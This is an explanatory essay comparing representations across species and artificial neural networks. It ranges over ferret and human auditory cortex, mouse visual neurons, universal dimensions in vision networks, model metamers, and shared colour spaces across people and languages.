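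Ferrets and humans both had frequency maps, and the researchers could predict much of the human response to synthetic sounds from the ferret response. One pattern of activity in the ferrets favoured speech over other natural sounds, but it also favoured synthetic speech, so it was a response to the modulations typical of speech. If the researchers had played only natural sounds, they might have concluded that ferrets and humans share a speech detector.

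Speech and music matter to people but not to ferrets, so a second experiment added 30 ferret calls to further speech and music. The ferrets' responses to real and synthetic calls still differed very little. Only one of the three ferrets showed a significantly larger difference for calls than for speech and music, and the difference did not increase outside the primary area in any of them. Some of the ferrets could probably tell real calls from synthetic ones, though, because one moved more during the real calls and another showed a similar but weaker tendency. Landemard and colleagues therefore don't claim that ferrets lack representations of complicated sounds, which may be more scattered or lie outside auditory cortex.

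Ferrets have a hierarchy in their auditory cortex. Landemard, Bimbard and Boubenec (2025), in *Hierarchical encoding of natural sound mixtures in ferret auditory cortex*, found that background noise affects responses to a foreground sound less in non-primary areas than in the primary area, as it does in people.

### Harmonic tones in people and monkeys

Macaques are much more closely related to people than ferrets are, but their auditory cortex also differs from ours. In 2019, Sam Norman-Haignere and colleagues scanned people and macaques with fMRI while playing harmonic tones and noise. A harmonic tone combines frequencies that are whole-number multiples of a fundamental frequency, as in a sung vowel or a note on a violin. The two species had similar frequency maps, but people also had regions that responded much more strongly to harmonic tones than to noise. In macaques this difference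 was much smaller, even when the researchers used macaque calls.

Other research points to similarities between people and monkeys. *The harmonic organization of auditory cortex* (Wang, 2013) describes regions that respond selectively to harmonic pitch in both humans and non-human primates. Much of the relevant single-neuron research comes from marmosets, which are small, highly vocal South American monkeys. *Neuronal Correlates of Auditory Streaming in Monkey Auditory Cortex for Tone Sequences* cites evidence that New World monkeys, the group that includes marmosets, hear the "missing fundamental". For example, a tone made of 400, 600 and 800 cycles per second has a pitch of 200 even though that frequency is absent.

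Researchers also use different tests for a pitch response. *Distribution of multiunit pitch responses recorded intracranially from human auditory cortex* suggests that the difference in tests may explain some of the apparent disagreement between species. A neuron can prefer harmonic tones to noise without responding to a missing fundamental, so it might count as a pitch neuron in one experiment and not in another.

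Even the frequency maps in the primary auditory area may be arranged differently in people and macaques. Besle, Mougin and colleagues (2018) reported evidence for this from high-resolution scans in *Is Human Auditory Cortex Organization Compatible With the Monkey Model?*, although researchers had generally assumed that the arrangement was the same. As with orientation maps in V1, this would be a difference in the arrangement of a feature that both species have.

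### The same person in two stories

The medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the amygdala, lies beyond the visual pathway and helps form memories. Some human neurons there respond to a particular person in many different pictures, and even to the person's name. Neuroscientists often call these cells *concept neurons*. In rats and monkeys, by contrast, hippocampal neurons tend to change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes.

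In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether human neurons do the same. They recorded 737 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons, in nine epilepsy patients. Each patient learned four short stories, usually two about one familiar person and two about another, each in a different setting. In one story, the patient met the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas.

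Of the 33 units that distinguished between the people (or, in five cases, between places), only one responded differently to the two stories about the same person. When patients retold the stories from memory, without seeing the person's picture, none of the 22 units the researchers could test responded differently between the two stories. A program that used all the recorded units correctly identified the person in a story 84% of the time, but it did no better than chance at identifying which of that person's stories it was.

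Rey and colleagues suggest that human memory may work on a different principle, combining a fixed code for a person with a fixed code for a place, and they speculate that language may contribute to this. Their conclusion is tentative because the experiments differed so much. Many of the rodent experiments used animals moving through unfamiliar or altered surroundings, whereas the patients sat in bed and heard stories about people they already knew. Rey and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison needs the same or an equivalent task in each species, and that unfamiliar people might give a different result. Two earlier studies of single human neurons reported responses to combinations of a person and a context, although Rey and colleagues question their evidence.

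The neurons may also respond to something less abstract than a person. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* reports recordings from 3,173 neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus. Some responded to a particular region of a space of visual features, so that each neuron responded to several things that look alike. Cao and colleagues propose that the brain uses these regions to turn detailed visual features into categories. If so, the difference between people and monkeys might lie in how memory uses visual features rather than in whether the brain has concepts. Testing this would require having monkeys do the same tasks.

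### Methods, experience or evolved needs?

Differences in method explain the contrast in concept neurons well and the weak agreement about individual faces reasonably well, but they explain the results in hearing less well. Landemard and colleagues used ultrasound for the ferrets and fMRI for the people, but both methods track blood flow. The ferret recordings were also more reliable and more finely resolved, which should have made any difference between responses to real and synthetic sounds easier to find. Norman-Haignere and colleagues used fMRI in both species. Neither ultrasound nor fMRI can detect a code that depends on the precise timing of spikes, so ferrets could have such a code for their calls. Even if they did, the large increase in blood flow that real speech causes in people would need an explanation.

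Experience is harder to rule out. The human regions respond to speech in a foreign language, and their response to music does not depend on musical training, but everyone in the experiments had heard speech and music for years. Monkeys raised without seeing faces don't develop normal face patches, and growing up without speech might have a similar effect on auditory cortex. However, ferrets do hear ferret calls, and two of the three in the experiment had raised a litter. If familiar and important sounds were enough to produce the human pattern, the ferrets should have shown some sign of it for those calls.

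That result also counts against a simple version of the evolutionary explanation, in which every species develops special responses to its own calls. Perhaps only animals that depend heavily on complicated sounds need such responses. Landemard and colleagues suggest testing marmosets. Macaques are more closely related to people than marmosets are, so a strong response to call structure in marmosets but not in macaques would be better explained by the animals' needs than by their ancestry. *Comparison of non-invasive, scalp-recorded auditory steady-state responses* hints at such a difference, reporting more prominent responses to the harmonics of rapid clicks in marmosets than in macaques. But these responses were also more prominent in marmosets than in people, which would not be expected if they reflected the needs of speech.

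Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt hypothesis fits the pattern in hearing, because humans and ferrets both encode frequency and modulation but respond differently to speech. The natural abstraction hypothesis can also accommodate it, if ferrets are not capable enough to need everything that people extract from sound. A better test would be to train ferrets from an early age to tell syllables or melodies apart. If their cortex came to respond more to real speech than to the matched version, experience would explain much of the species difference. If it did not, even after the ferrets mastered the task, evolved differences in the auditory cortex would be a much more likely explanation.

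## Artificial networks as a further kind of observer

Inheritance could explain a feature that any two animals share, but artificial networks have no ancestors. A network starts with random connection strengths, and a training program adjusts them slightly after each batch of pictures until the network does its task well. With networks, unlike with animals, experimenters can also train the same design twenty times from different random starts, change the task but keep the pictures, or examine a network before it has learned anything.

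Networks are not completely independent of people, though. As Bosch and colleagues pointed out, people took the photographs and named the categories. Engineers also borrowed from biology when they designed *convolutional networks*. These networks pass small filters over the whole image and combine the results in layer after layer, much as Hubel and Wiesel thought complex cells combine signals from simple cells. Most of the networks that researchers compare with brains also perform tasks that people find useful. If a network and a mouse share a feature, the reason could still be similar pictures, similar purposes or a design partly copied from biology.

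### A feature that turned up in a network first

Olah and colleagues suggested that the high-low frequency detector might be a feature that researchers would find first in a network and then in a brain. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes how researchers found these detectors while cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Fifteen units in one layer responded to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other. The researchers had not expected such units, so they checked them in several ways. A program started from random noise and adjusted the image until it excited a unit as much as possible, and the result always had a finely patterned side and a smooth side. The photographs that excited the units most also had this contrast. One showed a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background. The researchers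 also made artificial pictures with a fine pattern next to a coarse one and rotated them. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

The connections explain how the detectors work. One group of units in the preceding layers responds to fine detail at any orientation, and another group responds to coarse patterns. Let *H* and *L* be the responses of these two groups on each side of a boundary. A detector for fine detail on the left then computes roughly

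response ≈ (H_left − H_right) + (L_right − L_left)

If each value is 0 or 1, the preferred picture gives 2, its mirror image gives −2, and a picture that is fine all over or coarse all over gives 0.

The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find object boundaries, often regardless of which side is finer. But the detectors also respond where there is no object boundary, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

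The researchers found similar units in three other networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also found a few candidates in a network trained to recognize places rather than objects. All of these networks had learned from photographs, where a sharp subject against a blurred background comes partly from camera lenses and photographers' taste. The feature might therefore reflect how photographs look rather than how the world looks, which is one reason to look for it in an animal.

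### Searching mouse visual cortex

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in mouse V1. The study used an *inception loop*, in which researchers record neural activity, build a model that predicts it, use the model to create artificial images, and show those images to the same living animal.

On the first day, an awake mouse saw 5,100 photographs for half a second each while the researchers recorded thousands of V1 neurons with calcium imaging. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any picture, allowing for the mouse's eye movements, pupil size and running. They tested it on 100 photographs left out of the training. After correction for noise, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from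 14 mice.

Researchers can test far more pictures on such a model than on a mouse. Ding and colleagues first made the picture *x\** that, according to the model, would excite a given neuron most. They then made twenty more pictures that differed from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, but still met the condition

f(xᵢ) ≥ 0.85 × f(x\*)

where *f* is the predicted response. Whatever stays the same across the twenty pictures is something the neuron needs, and whatever varies is something it tolerates. The method gave the right answer for simulated cells of known types. For a simple cell, it produced twenty nearly identical Gabor patches. For a complex cell, it produced patches with the same orientation and stripe width but with the stripes in different positions.

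Then the researchers showed the pictures to the mice. In 500 neurons from eight animals, the varied pictures evoked about 75% of the response to the best picture, fairly close to the predicted 85%. As a control, they also showed randomly altered versions of the best picture, which differed from it less, pixel by pixel, than the varied pictures did. These altered pictures evoked only 55% as much activity as the varied ones, so the model had correctly predicted which changes the real neurons tolerate.

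Many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field but responded to almost any piece of a larger sheet of one texture in the other part. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*, and it distinguishes these neurons from both simple and complex cells. To test it, they built new pictures from only these two components, and the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they had to the varied pictures. When they filled the whole receptive field with pieces of texture instead, the response fell to 31%.

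Earlier experimenters could easily have missed this. Ding and colleagues searched more than 41 million patches of natural photographs, and the model predicted that only 0.006% would excite a neuron as strongly as the synthesized pictures.

The texture part of the receptive field also preferred finer detail than the fixed part in about 77% of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, and coarser detail in about 5%. To test whether the neurons favoured boundaries between fine and coarse regions, the researchers took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes. The model predicted that 39% of the neurons would respond best to a boundary where only the width of the stripes changed, 22% to one where only their orientation changed, and 38% to one where both changed. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes with no boundary.

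### How close is the match?

The network units and the mouse neurons have the same general arrangement, but the details differ.

| | Network detectors | Mouse neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fine side | Fine detail in general | Any piece of one preferred texture |
| Coarse side | Coarse patterns in general | One particular pattern |
| Fine detail on one side, coarse on the other | In every detector, by definition | In about 77% of sampled neurons |
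| Contribution of each side | Nearly equal | Texture part alone gives 74% of the response, fixed part alone 33% |

The mouse neurons' responses depend on more than how fine the detail is. When Ding and colleagues replaced a neuron's preferred texture with one that suited another neuron, the response fell to 74%. When they replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs, it fell to 55%. In the model, fineness alone correlated only weakly with the response, typically at 0.09 in the texture part and −0.14 in the fixed part. As with the network units, a preference for fine detail next to coarse is therefore a common tendency among these neurons rather than their defining property.

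The evidence for the two-part structure is stronger than the evidence for the fine-coarse boundary, because the researchers confirmed the two-part structure in living mice but used the striped birds to test the model. Showing mice the same rotated fine-and-coarse pictures that the researchers used on InceptionV1 would allow a more direct comparison.

In the preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), Ding and colleagues say they adapted their technique for making varied pictures from earlier work on artificial networks. But they apparently did not use that work to decide which feature to look for. The technique rewards only strong responses and variety, so it has no built-in preference for fine detail on one side. The published paper mentions the network detectors only in its discussion, and the researchers say that patterns in their own results led them to test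 boundaries between fine and coarse regions. This makes the match more convincing, because people who look for a particular feature can often find something like it. The match was not a prediction, though, since nobody said beforehand what result would have counted as a failure.

The preprint's abstract suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits this claim, and the discussion says only that the feature may be common to both. The evidence better supports this more cautious wording. Ding and colleagues come close to meeting Olah and colleagues' standard, because they found a recognizably related feature that biologists had not described in this form. The mouse results are also evidence against the idea that the feature is an artefact of photography, since photographers' habits did not shape the mouse visual system.

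Olah and colleagues claim that both features and circuits are universal, but the evidence for circuits is thinner. Ding and colleagues used a wiring map of one mouse's visual cortex to examine 706 connected pairs of neurons. They scored neurons on how varied their preferred pictures are, and the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sending one on average. The difference was 0.14 for pairs that ran close enough to connect but did not. This small effect suggests that tolerance builds up from one neuron to the next, as it does in artificial networks, but it does not show that the mouse's two-part neurons arise from fine-detail cells connecting to one side and coarse-pattern cells to the other.

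It is also unclear whether primates have such neurons. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues describe mouse receptive fields as diverging from the Gabor-like ones of primates, so a feature of mouse V1 may not exist in human V1. People tend to see the more finely patterned side of a boundary as the object. This suggests that humans might have such neurons, but many different circuits could produce the same tendency.

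### Dimensions that many networks share

Comparing features one at a time is slow, and it favours features that a person can recognize. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, instead scored more than 200,000 dimensions of network activity automatically. They divided the activity of each layer into dimensions with principal components analysis, then asked how well other networks could predict each one:

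universality of *d* = median( r_d,1 , r_d,2 , … , r_d,m )

Here r_d,j is the correlation between the real values of dimension *d* and the values predicted by a weighted sum of network *j*'s activity, measured on pictures not used to fit the weights. A dimension that every other network can reproduce scores close to 1, and one that is specific to a single network scores close to 0.

They calculated each dimension's *brain similarity* in the same way, except that they made the predictions from fMRI recordings and averaged over people. The recordings came from the eight Natural Scenes participants, who had all seen the same 872 photographs.

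| Networks compared | Dimensions | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | Same, allowing for each dimension's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with different random starts | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different designs | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 with different training tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions were close to zero on both scores. A few were high on both, and hardly any were similar to the brain without also being common among networks. The last column adjusts for variance, because universal dimensions tend to have the most variance and such dimensions are easier to predict from anything. The relationship was weaker after this adjustment but did not disappear.

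The untrained networks have the highest correlation, but this does not show that learning is unnecessary, because the correlations compare only the order of the dimensions, not how high their scores are. Random filters produce dimensions that other random filters share, for the same reason that randomly wired smell neurons agree about odours. However, the most universal dimensions in the untrained networks were much less similar to the brain than those in trained networks. Learning therefore adds something that brains and trained networks share, beyond what the pictures would produce in any network.

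Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten, or even five, most universal dimensions and compared it with visual cortex using RSA. The trained networks' scores did not fall, and on average rose slightly. A few dimensions therefore account for essentially all of the similarity that RSA detects.

People and networks may still share more than ten dimensions, because RSA is also sensitive to only a handful of the few hundred dimensions that Gauthaman and colleagues, whose team included Bonner, found people share with one another. Chen and Bonner's result is better evidence of what a typical network-brain score measures than of how much people and networks have in common.

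The shared dimensions capture more than edges and brightness. Chen and Bonner found universal dimensions at every depth. In the second-to-last layer, the hundred most universal ones grouped photographs by subject, such as people, animals, food and sports. Distances between photographs along these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with distances calculated from written captions. The correlation was zero for the hundred least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the universal dimensions of untrained networks.

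All of these scores depend on which networks are in the comparison. Chen and Bonner note that if a set of networks were all trained to count red pixels, the number of red pixels would score as a universal feature within that set, even though it is useless. The networks in their main comparisons had learned from similar pictures. In a preliminary test with networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces or places, some strongly shared dimensions remained, and these were again the ones most similar to the brain.

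### What makes a dimension universal?

A larger comparison looked at what the shared dimensions contain and which networks have them. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, gave 162 vision networks 22,248 pictures of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories. For each network, they made a table *S* of the similarities between pictures and looked for a smaller table *W*, with no negative numbers, such that

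S ≈ W Wᵀ

Each of the 50 columns of *W* is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each picture belongs to it. Because the entries cannot be negative, dimensions can add to a picture's description but never cancel one another, which makes them easier to interpret. For every pair of networks, the researchers matched their dimensions one to one. They then scored each dimension by how closely it resembled its partners in the other networks, after subtracting the agreement that shuffled pictures would give.

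The highest score was 0.54, while runs of the same analysis on a single network typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across networks. People then looked at the pictures that belonged most strongly to each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions reflected the kind of object, alone or together with its appearance. The choice of test pictures probably contributed to this result, since a collection assembled from lists of object names makes categories easy to find. However, the ranking of networks stayed much the same with a different collection of cluttered scenes.

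Networks with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in macaque IT (a correlation of 0.74 across networks) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). The more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted people's choices slightly but reliably more often than the less universal half (42% of the time versus 37%, where guessing would give 33%).

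Two findings fit poorly with the Platonic view. Huh and colleagues expected larger and more capable networks to converge more, but universality was unrelated to a network's size (0.08) or its accuracy at classifying photographs (−0.04). The dimensions specific to one network also contributed as much to its similarity table as the universal ones did. Much of how a network organizes pictures is therefore specific to that network, and this part is less useful for predicting brains and behaviour.

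Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, but some of their comparisons are too small to support this firmly. One involved only nine networks and could have missed a substantial effect. Their larger contrasts suggest that tasks and experience matter. A group of networks trained on tasks such as removing noise or estimating depth scored between 0.05 and 0.12 on average, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the networks. Within that group, networks trained to recognize objects or scenes scored highest. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored about half as much as similar networks trained on varied objects. The convergent abstraction hypothesis would predict this.

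### When the score depends on the measure

Some similarity measures give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues at EPFL, who re-examined the Platonic hypothesis in 2026, found that simply making networks wider or deeper can raise the scores.

The effect of width is easy to calculate for centred kernel alignment, a common measure that compares two whole similarity tables, including each picture's similarity to itself. Suppose that two networks have *p* units each and respond to *n* pictures completely at random. Their expected score is about

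p / (p + n)

With 1,000 pictures, two unrelated networks of 100 units will score about 0.09, and two of 4,000 units will score about 0.8. Different pictures produce nearly unrelated patterns in a wide random network, so both tables look alike, with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Depth can also raise the score if researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, because more layers give more chances for a high score by luck.

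Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores for shuffled pictures. Most of the apparent agreement in overall geometry between networks trained on different kinds of data then disappeared, but agreement in which items were neighbours remained. For example, two networks may both place a photograph of a spaniel among other dogs but differ in how far they place dogs from bridges.

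This is a serious problem for the claim that networks converge as they grow, but a less serious one for the comparisons with brains. Chen and Bonner tested their predictions on new pictures, and their RSA tables left out each picture's similarity to itself. They also chose the best layer on one set of pictures and scored it on another, so a layer that did well by chance on the first set would have had no advantage on the second. Mahner and colleagues corrected their universality scores with shuffled pictures. They did not find more universality in larger networks, which is consistent with Gröger and colleagues' explanation of the earlier trend.

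### Pictures that are the same only to the network

Two observers can agree on every photograph and still disagree about other images. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested networks with *model metamers*, which are physically different stimuli that produce the same activity at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they started with noise *x′* and adjusted it to minimize

‖ f_k(x′) − f_k(x) ‖²

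where *x* is a natural picture or sound and f_k is the network's activity at stage *k*. If the network discards the same information as a person, someone who recognizes the original should recognize its metamer too.

People could usually recognize metamers made from early stages, but those from late stages often looked or sounded like noise to them, even though the network still classified them correctly. This happened in both vision and hearing, and in networks trained with and without labels. Networks that placed higher in the usual rankings of how well they predict brain activity did not consistently have more recognizable metamers.

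The result fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis. It is also strong evidence against taking a high RSA score as a sign that a network and a person use the same abstraction, because an abstraction is defined partly by what it leaves out.

But the mismatch was mostly specific to each network. Other networks often could not recognize a network's metamers either, and the ones they did recognize tended to be those that people recognized. This agrees with the later work on universal dimensions, in which the dimensions that networks share are the most like the brain's. Feather and colleagues also made the metamers easier for people to recognize by training networks to resist small, misleading changes to their input, though a gap between networks and people remained.

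Ding and colleagues' varied pictures are a partial equivalent of metamers for a real brain, since they are different images that excite one neuron about equally. But a program could identify which of two such pictures the mouse was seeing from the activity of all the recorded V1 neurons, with a median accuracy of 80% (chance was 50%). A metamer is a much stricter test because it has to match an entire stage of a network at once, and nobody can yet make one for an entire stage of a living brain.

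### Better classifiers are not always better models of IT

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that the better a model was at recognizing objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in macaque IT. This encouraged the idea that any system that learns to recognize objects well would develop similar representations, and that further progress in computer vision would bring networks closer to the brain.

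The trend did not last. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that newer networks were getting worse at predicting IT as they became more accurate, and that they relied on different parts of the image from those that drove the neurons. Gokce and Schrimpf later trained hundreds of networks under controlled conditions and found that the match with neurons levelled off rather than declined, even as larger networks kept behaving more like people. Mahner and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a network's universality predicted its fit to IT but was not predicted by its accuracy.

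Accuracy probably helps at first because a network that cannot recognize objects lacks most of the relevant features. After that, a network can gain accuracy from details that people and monkeys do not use, such as slight regularities in texture. Linsley and colleagues improved networks' fit to IT by training them to rely on the parts of images that matter to people. Mahner and colleagues examined nine networks that other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgements, and found that eight had become more universal. These results are useful for building human-like networks, but they weaken the case that such representations arise without help, because the extra information came from people.

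### Many models with the same score

If networks with very different designs predict brain activity equally well, the brain may have features that any good visual system needs, or the test may be too easy to distinguish between the networks. In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks with human visual cortex. They found that design and training goals made little difference to the scores when other factors were equal, and that training pictures mattered more. They suspected that the usual methods were too flexible, since networks with clearly different representations got similar scores.

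Chen and Bonner's findings offer a more favourable explanation. If every network has the same few brain-like dimensions along with thousands of its own, all of them will score about equally well even though most of what they represent differs. The flexibility of the fitting formula cannot be the full explanation, because the relationship between universality and brain similarity also held when Chen and Bonner matched dimensions one to one, without reweighting.

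Networks with equal scores may still compute the shared dimensions differently from one another, or from the brain. Different features can rise and fall together on ordinary photographs, like the fur detector and dog detector in Olah and colleagues' example. To tell such features apart, researchers could make pictures on which the networks' predictions disagree as much as possible, then record which prediction matches the brain's response. The inception loop already allows this for single neurons in mice.

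## Colour judgements and word meanings compared between people

Brain recordings show which things a person's brain distinguishes, but experimenters can also ask people how similar two things are. The answers can be used to build the same kind of distance table as neural responses, for concepts as well as sensations. Colour is a useful place to start because it depends directly on cells in the eye, whereas the meaning of a word like "finch" depends on many other things.

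### Matching colours without labels

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected judgements of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had the red-green type. In each trial, participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled answers from groups of 128 people.

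For each group, a program then gave every colour *i* a position xᵢ by minimizing

Σ ( ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − S_ij )² + λ Σ ‖xᵢ‖₁

where S_ij is a rating of how different colours *i* and *j* look. The first term makes the distances match the ratings, and the second, which adds up the absolute sizes of the coordinates, discourages dimensions that the ratings don't need. Unsupervised alignment, which uses only the distances within each group, then paired the colours of one group with those of another. The researchers repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups. The percentages below are averages over the 20 pairs, and the correlations come from one example pair of each kind.

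| Groups compared | Correlation between distance tables | Colour paired with itself | Right colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence of agreement between people than they look. Two random groups from one population will have similar averages even if its members differ a lot, because individual differences cancel out. These rows do show that the average colour space is irregular enough to identify most colours, at least approximately, from the distances between them alone. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing two individuals in this way would take more than 4,000 ratings from each.

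The third row is more informative. Reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind groups' space and far apart in the typical groups' space, which was apparently enough to make the matching fail. Representational similarity analysis would have made the two groups look fairly alike, with a correlation of 0.66. In simulations, matching between structures that correlated at about 0.7 ranged from near-perfect to chance. The colour-blind participants used a scale from −4 to 4 instead of 0 to 7, which may have contributed to the mismatch, but it is hard to see how this would have moved reds and greens closer together.

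All the participants were native English speakers, so the two populations had much the same language and surroundings and differed mainly in their eyes. This comparison comes close to a proper test of the "similar sense organs" explanation, and it shows that the geometry of colour depends on the receptors. An earlier paper from the same group, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2024), compared people with GPT-4, a language model. GPT-4's colour distances could be aligned with those of people with typical vision, but colour-blind people's distances aligned with neither. A learner can therefore pick up the typical structure from text, although colour-blind people, who know the same language, still judge actual patches by what they see.

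Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as a necessary condition for two people to have the same experience of red, but they don't claim that it proves they do. They note that a language model can meet the same condition.

### Predicting a colour from other people's brains

Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels looked for shared colour responses in the brain. They scanned 15 people with fMRI in two kinds of session (Dolan, 2025, *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*). In one, a black-and-white checkerboard moved across the visual field, which showed which part of the cortex responds to each location. In the other, people watched expanding red, green or yellow rings, with each colour shown at two brightness levels.

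The researchers lined up the 15 brains using only the black-and-white recordings. They then trained a program on some people's responses to the coloured rings and tested it on a new person's responses. It identified the colour more often than chance. They could also predict which colour a given voxel in a new brain would respond to most. These predictions worked best in V1 and V2, and in two mid-level areas, human V4 and LO1 (towards the side of the back of the brain).

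A colourless pattern can align brains for colour because the cortex's response to colour varies with position in the visual field. In some areas, for example, the cortex that handles the centre of gaze responded more strongly to yellow, while the cortex that handles the edges responded more strongly to red or green. The arrangement differed between areas but was similar from person to person.

A common layout of regional colour preferences is therefore a different kind of result from a shared colour space. Two people could have the same regional preferences and still differ over whether orange looks closer to red or to yellow, and three colours are too few to test this. According to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025), Bannert and Bartels suspect that a functional or evolutionary pressure produced the common layout. The experiment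 gives no evidence that people learned it. A good follow-up would include blue, which the visual system processes differently, and people with atypical colour vision. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way?* notes that all 15 participants had normal vision.

Rosenthal, Singh, Hermann and others came closer to measuring a colour space in the brain. They used magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons, to compare the brain's responses to different colours. The geometry of these similarities could account for two common patterns in how people name colours, one of which is that they name warm colours more precisely than cool ones. A program trained on brain responses to colour words could also recognize which colour a person was seeing, but only from activity well after the colour appeared. Colour names and sensations therefore seem to share some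 brain activity, but not in the first response to a colour.

### One colour space, many vocabularies

People with typical vision may share a colour space but divide it into different categories. For example, English has one basic word for blue, while Italian has *azzurro* and *blu*. The main evidence on these differences is the World Color Survey, which covered 110 unwritten languages of small, non-industrial societies. According to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, the interviewers asked an average of 24 speakers of each language to name 330 coloured chips.

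Languages vary widely in how many basic colour terms they have. But *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* reports that when Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages in 1969, they found that the borders between terms tend to fall in about the same places. If so, speakers of a language with fewer terms mostly lack some distinctions rather than draw conflicting ones.

In 2007, Terry Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed that colour vocabularies are near-optimal ways of dividing an uneven space. They placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance roughly corresponds to how different two colours look. They then gave each pair of chips a similarity *s* that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, and scored a division of the chips as

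W = Σ (same category) s_ij + Σ (different categories) (1 − s_ij)

A vocabulary scores higher when it groups similar colours together and keeps dissimilar ones apart. For example, if two reds have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and a green has a similarity of 0.1 to each red, grouping the reds and leaving the green by itself scores 2.7. Giving each colour its own name scores 1.9, and using one name for all three scores 1.1.

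As *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* notes, the survey's colours form an irregular sphere in this space. The explanation depends on this irregularity, because in a perfectly even sphere a good set of boundaries would be just as good after any rotation, and different languages would have no reason to put them in the same places. The best divisions that Regier and colleagues found by computer resembled the colour systems of some real languages.

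However, they considered only systems of up to six categories. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, applied the same criterion to larger systems. The results were mixed for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory for eleven, the number in most industrialized societies. They suggest that other criteria begin to matter as vocabularies grow. The shape of the space apparently constrains the first few divisions much more than the later ones.

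One of those other criteria may be what people need to talk about. In a talk abstract in *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision (APCV), 2019*, the neuroscientist Bevil Conway describes a universal pattern in colour naming that reflects the colours of objects rather than the rest of the scene. Objects tend to have warmer colours than their backgrounds, which would explain why people name warm colours more precisely. On this account, the world helps shape colour categories, but only through what speakers find worth mentioning.

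The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, show how loosely a shared colour space can constrain words. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, found that many Hadza had no name for many of the colours they saw, and that they agreed little on names for most of those colours, despite having similar eyes, similar surroundings and the same language. Even so, the way individuals used their terms showed early forms of the categories familiar from other languages, scattered across the community.

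These findings fit the weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows a small range of useful abstractions, better than the strong version. But it is unclear whether experience of the outside world narrows that range. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* argues that part of the constraint comes from the cone cells of the human eye. If so, an animal with different cones could have a different set of good colour boundaries.

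### What blind people know about colour

Colour categories do not seem to depend entirely on the eye, because people blind from birth reason about colour in much the same way as sighted people. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared blind and sighted adults. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups judged two bananas, or two stop signs, more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about invented objects, which nobody could have heard described.

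*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. They must learn this through language, because no sense other than sight detects colour. People who have never seen colour can therefore learn some of the same colour structure as sighted people by talking to them. This convergence comes from teaching, so it differs from two learners finding an abstraction independently.

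What blind people learn about appearance from language has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Kim and others in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups, so colour had less weight in their concepts of these foods.

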